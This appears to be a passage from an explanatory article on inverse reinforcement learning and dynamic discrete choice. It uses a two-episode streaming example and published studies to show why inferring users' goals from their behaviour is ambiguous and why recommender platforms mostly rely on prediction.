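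With the rewards above, about 149 of 1,000 viewers never start the series, 40 quit after the first episode and 811 watch both. An analyst who has only these three numbers can work backwards, provided that quitting and never starting are both worth 0:

1. After the first episode, 811 viewers continue and 40 quit. The logarithm of 811/40 is about 3, so the second episode is worth 3.
2. A viewer who gets this far has a choice worth log(exp(3) + exp(0)) = 3.05. It is worth slightly more than 3 because she can still quit if she isn't in the mood.
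3. At the beginning, 851 viewers start and 149 don't, so starting is worth log(851/149) = 1.74 in total.
4. The later choice contributes 0.9 × 3.05 = 2.74 of this. The first episode itself is therefore worth 1.74 − 2.74 = −1.

A one-step model attributes the whole 1.74 to the first episode, whereas IRL can attribute it to the second. Both predict the number of starts equally well, but a platform that relied on the one-step model might look for more episodes like the first, which viewers only tolerate.

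This depends on viewers knowing what is coming. If they didn't know that the series would improve, something else must have persuaded them to start, such as a good trailer. The one-step estimate would then better describe what they expected from the first episode.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The analyst assumed that quitting is worth 0 and that the discount factor is 0.9. Other assumptions fit the same 1,000 viewers exactly:

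| | Quitting costs nothing | Quitting is unpleasant | Viewers don't plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reward for episode one | −1 | 0.8 | 1.74 |
| Reward for episode two | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reward for quitting after episode one | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Viewers who start | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Starters who watch episode two | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Viewers who would watch episode one if there were no episode two | 27% | 69% | 85% |

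If quitting is unpleasant, viewers quite enjoy both episodes but hate to leave a story unfinished. Continuing and quitting are each worth 2 less than in the first column, so the gap between them is still 3. This lowers the value of starting by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but the first episode's reward is 1.8 higher, which cancels the loss. The same adjustment works with any number in place of 2, so even a log of a million viewers would not narrow the range of possible answers.

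The last row of the table shows when the ambiguity matters. All three explanations make the same predictions for the series as it is. But if the service released the first episode as a stand-alone film, the predicted share of viewers who would watch it is 27%, 69% or 85%, depending on the explanation.

Economists usually resolve this with an anchor, an action whose reward they fix in advance, often at zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, fixing the reward for quitting at zero selects the first column. If viewers actually hate unfinished stories, the analyst will then report that a fairly good episode is dull, and nothing in the log will reveal the mistake.

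### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists arrived at the same model from a different starting point. In 1987, John Rust studied how a manager decides when to replace bus engines. An old engine costs more to maintain, but a new one is expensive, so the manager weighs present costs against future ones. Rust's method infers these costs from the manager's decisions. According to *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025), this work founded the study of dynamic discrete choice, and the bus problem is still its standard test.

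Rust's method has two nested loops. The inner loop solves the manager's planning problem for one guess at the costs, and the outer loop adjusts the guess to make the recorded decisions more likely. Solving the problem again for every guess takes too long when there are many states. In 1993, Hotz and Miller showed that analysts can avoid some of this work by calculating differences in value from how often people choose each action, much as the 811 viewers who continued and the 40 who quit gave the value of the second episode.

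Kang proves that dynamic discrete choice and maximum-entropy IRL lead to the same formulas under standard settings, but the two fields explain the randomness in people's choices differently. Economists treat it as the logit model's random error, which might represent a passing mood that only the person choosing knows about. In maximum-entropy IRL, the person chooses partly at random because her objective includes a reward for varied choices.

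Records of behaviour can't distinguish these explanations, but the choice between them can change an estimate of how well off somebody is. A viewer who quit an episode on a tired evening made the right choice if her mood is a real part of what she wants, but missed a good episode if the randomness stands for mistakes. The model of French job seekers used the economists' interpretation, since it counted each person's random taste for a vacancy as part of what they would gain from the job.

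Economists and IRL researchers also tend to have different goals. As Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain explain, economists look for one exact reward function so they can simulate a change, such as sending customers a coupon, and they accept a strong assumption about the anchor to get it. IRL researchers often settle for a set of reward functions that fit the data. Others only want a machine to imitate an expert, which Kang and colleagues show is a strictly easier problem. A machine can copy the 85% and 95% in the series example without knowing what either episode is worth, but the copy may fail when the environment changes.

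Their method combines the two traditions. It trains a neural network to give values that make the recorded choices likely and are consistent from one step to the next. It doesn't need a separate estimate of the transition probabilities, which makes it more practical when there are many states. It matched or beat existing methods on simulated bus data, including a version with a very large number of states. Simulation has the advantage that the true rewards are known, but the simulated managers behave as the model assumes, and real people may not.

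### Goals and mistakes

All the explanations in the table assume that viewers pursue their goals competently, apart from random slips. Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that psychologists have been documenting systematic departures from rational choice since the 1970s. Skalse and Abate (2024) add in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any IRL method needs a model of how behaviour depends on rewards, and that the true relationship in humans is very complex.

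One might hope to learn people's mistakes from the same data as their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is the way the agent turns rewards into actions. Many combinations produce the same actions. Take the woman who watched four episodes of a crime series at eleven at night:

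- She wanted to watch four episodes and did so.
- She wanted to go to bed and was bad at stopping.
- She wanted to avoid the series, but she always does the opposite of what serves her goals.
- She had no preference and carried on out of habit.

This problem is harder to resolve than the one in the table. Releasing the first episode on its own would show which of the table's three columns was right, because they make different predictions. But if the planner can be anything, each explanation of the woman's evening can fit whatever she does in any new situation.

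The third explanation is absurd, and scientists often reject such theories by preferring simpler ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this isn't enough, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. The third explanation differs from the first only in reversing both the woman's goals and how she pursues them.

An analyst therefore has to assume something about what counts as a mistake. For example, one could treat regret the next morning as evidence of a mistake, or assume that people choose less well when hurried, as the experiment with hurried film choices did. Behaviour can't show that such an assumption is right. This is the inversion problem in its most general form, and modelling a longer sequence of actions doesn't remove it.

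### A wrong list of options

The analyst also has to assume what the person could have done instead. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied a robot that learns what a person wants from her choices but is wrong about the options she had. Under certain conditions, some types of error did not worsen the robot's performance on average, but others could be particularly harmful. They suggest that robots could be designed to notice when a choice is implausible given the options they assume, and then check those options with the person.

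In a sequence of choices, an error about which options were available at one step can also distort the estimates for earlier steps. Suppose half of the viewers who start the series discover after the first episode that the second isn't available in their language. About 405 of the 851 starters then watch the second episode, and 446 stop. An analyst who assumes everyone could have continued will estimate the second episode's worth at −0.1, when its true worth is 3.

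The mistake also distorts the estimate for the first episode. Because the later choice now looks much less valuable, the analyst has to explain why so many people started by assigning the first episode a value of about 1.2, when its true value is −1. The analyst concludes that viewers enjoyed the first episode and were indifferent to the second, when in fact they disliked the first and loved the second. By contrast, overlooking an option that almost nobody would have taken would make little difference.

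This matters for recommender systems because their logs often don't record the other items the user could have chosen. A one-step model has the same problem with each choice, but it doesn't carry the error back to earlier choices.

### IRL in recommendation research

In *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, Li and de Rijke (2017) made one of the clearest attempts to infer users' own goals. They applied maximum-entropy IRL to visitors' use of information points in an archaeological museum, with 4,694 usable sessions, 3,559 by adults and 1,135 by children. They reduced each visitor's situation to one of 72 combinations of topic, object and time spent, and learned a separate set of weights for each age group.

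Food had the highest weight for both groups. Architecture had a weight of −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children. Death had a weight of 0.13 for adults and 0.65 for children. Li and de Rijke attribute the higher weight for children to children's curiosity about scary things.

The ambiguity of rewards affects that comparison. Each situation has exactly one topic, so adding the same number to all eight topic weights wouldn't change which of two equally long visits is more likely. The children's weights are higher for seven of the eight topics. If we measure the weight for death relative to each group's average topic weight, the gap between children and adults shrinks from 0.51 to about 0.15. The study also doesn't test whether the weights predict the behaviour of other visitors. It shows that the calculation is feasible, but it is weak evidence about what the visitors wanted.

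In *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) model the user as both the recommender's environment and an agent who picks items to maximise her own reward. That reward depends on her history, so a user who happens to hear a Taylor Swift song may want more of them, and may later get bored. The recommender learns this reward from her clicks and then plans a series of recommendations to increase it.

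On each page, the user in this model considers only the reward from her current choice and doesn't plan ahead. The paper shows that, in the version based on entropy, learning her reward amounts to fitting a logit model whose utilities depend on her history. Inference about the user in this version is therefore close to the one-step methods that IRL is supposed to improve on.

They compared their model with existing predictors on six datasets, measuring how often each model's first guess was the item the user chose. Theirs did better on music from Last.fm (24.1% compared with 21.4% for the best alternative) and worse on a set of shopping sessions (52.9% compared with 61.3%). On the other four, the gap was less than one percentage point. For the film, music and restaurant-review data, they also had to construct the options that users had supposedly seen. For example, they assumed that somebody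 who played a song had chosen between it and songs with similar timestamps. Errors in these lists could distort the inferred rewards.

The team couldn't run a live experiment, so they tested the recommendations on 1,000 simulated users of a news platform. With five articles on a page, the system that used the learned reward got a click on 77% of pages, while a similar system with a simple hand-set reward for clicks got 78%. The learned reward did better on shorter pages, with 74% compared with 68%. However, the simulated users followed the same kind of model the team had used to learn the reward, which may have favoured their system.

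Other studies use IRL to infer the recommender's own reward. In *Generative Inverse Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Recommendation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2020) trained a recommender to imitate examples of expert recommendations, so that engineers wouldn't have to design a reward function by hand. They report a higher click rate than several competing methods. The "online" platform was VirtualTB, a simulation of the shopping site Taobao. Training also used the rewards that the simulator returned, so the recommender didn't learn from inferred goals alone.

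*Adversarial Batch Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2023) uses two real shopping datasets and treats the logged items as the actions of an unknown earlier recommender. The method gives a high reward to choices that are more common in the log than in the new recommender's behaviour. The reward may therefore reflect the shop's aims and layout as well as what customers wanted.

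In their offline test, the item a customer clicked next was among the system's top five suggestions 33.1% of the time on one dataset and 27.5% on the other. The best alternatives reached 32.8% and 26.6%. These are small gains in prediction, and they don't show that the learned reward is closer to what customers value. The simulated and offline tests in these studies also don't show whether real users would be better served.

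### Why prediction still dominates

A platform that only has to rank a list doesn't need to know why people choose. If it can predict that 85% of viewers will start a series and 95% of those will continue, all three columns of the table lead to the same ranking. IRL's extra assumptions become worthwhile when someone wants to know what would happen under different conditions.

Even then, it is often easier for a platform to run an experiment. An economist who studies bus engines can't ask the manager to run the depot under ten different policies, so the economist has to use a model. But a streaming service can release the first episode on its own to 1% of its viewers and count how many watch it. Models are still useful for changes that are too expensive or too slow to test, which is why researchers at Netflix used a choice model to simulate a service with random recommendations. Their model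 treated each day as a separate choice, so they didn't need to model viewers' plans even though they were asking about different conditions.

Prediction also benefits more directly from the amount of data platforms have. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 contest to predict how people choose between gambles. Models based on psychology beat standard machine learning when there were only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, but a neural network with no built-in theory beat all the existing theories when trained on more than 10,000 pairs. They caution that such networks can struggle outside the setting they were trained in. A model that captures the reasons for people's decisions should cope better, but a large platform can retrain its predictor whenever the setting changes.

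IRL also needs much more computation. *Generative Adversarial Reward Learning for Generalized Behavior Tendency Inference* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) names two obstacles to using it to model users: applying a learned reward requires another computationally intensive round of reinforcement learning, and countless reward functions may fit the same behaviour. The museum study had 72 situations, whereas on a service with 7,000 titles, recording only the last three titles somebody watched would give 343 billion possible states. Neural networks can estimate values for states that were not in their training data, but those estimates depend on how well the network generalises.

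Another problem is that users often can't predict what their choices will lead to. A taxi driver's turn can be explained by the destination because the driver knows where each road leads, but someone scrolling through a feed doesn't know what the next post will be, and the platform may change its ranking next week. To infer a user's goals by treating her choices as a plan, an analyst would need to know what she expected to see. Her tastes may also change over time, while many IRL methods assume a fixed reward function.

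The assumption that people plan ahead is easier to defend when they can foresee the consequences of a choice. A job seeker who turns down a vacancy may be waiting for a better one, and the French job model includes this as the value of continuing to search. A dating app user may hold back a like because she has only a few each day, or because she knows the app will use it to choose her next suggestions. In these cases, a model that considers one choice at a time can wrongly infer that the person isn't interested.
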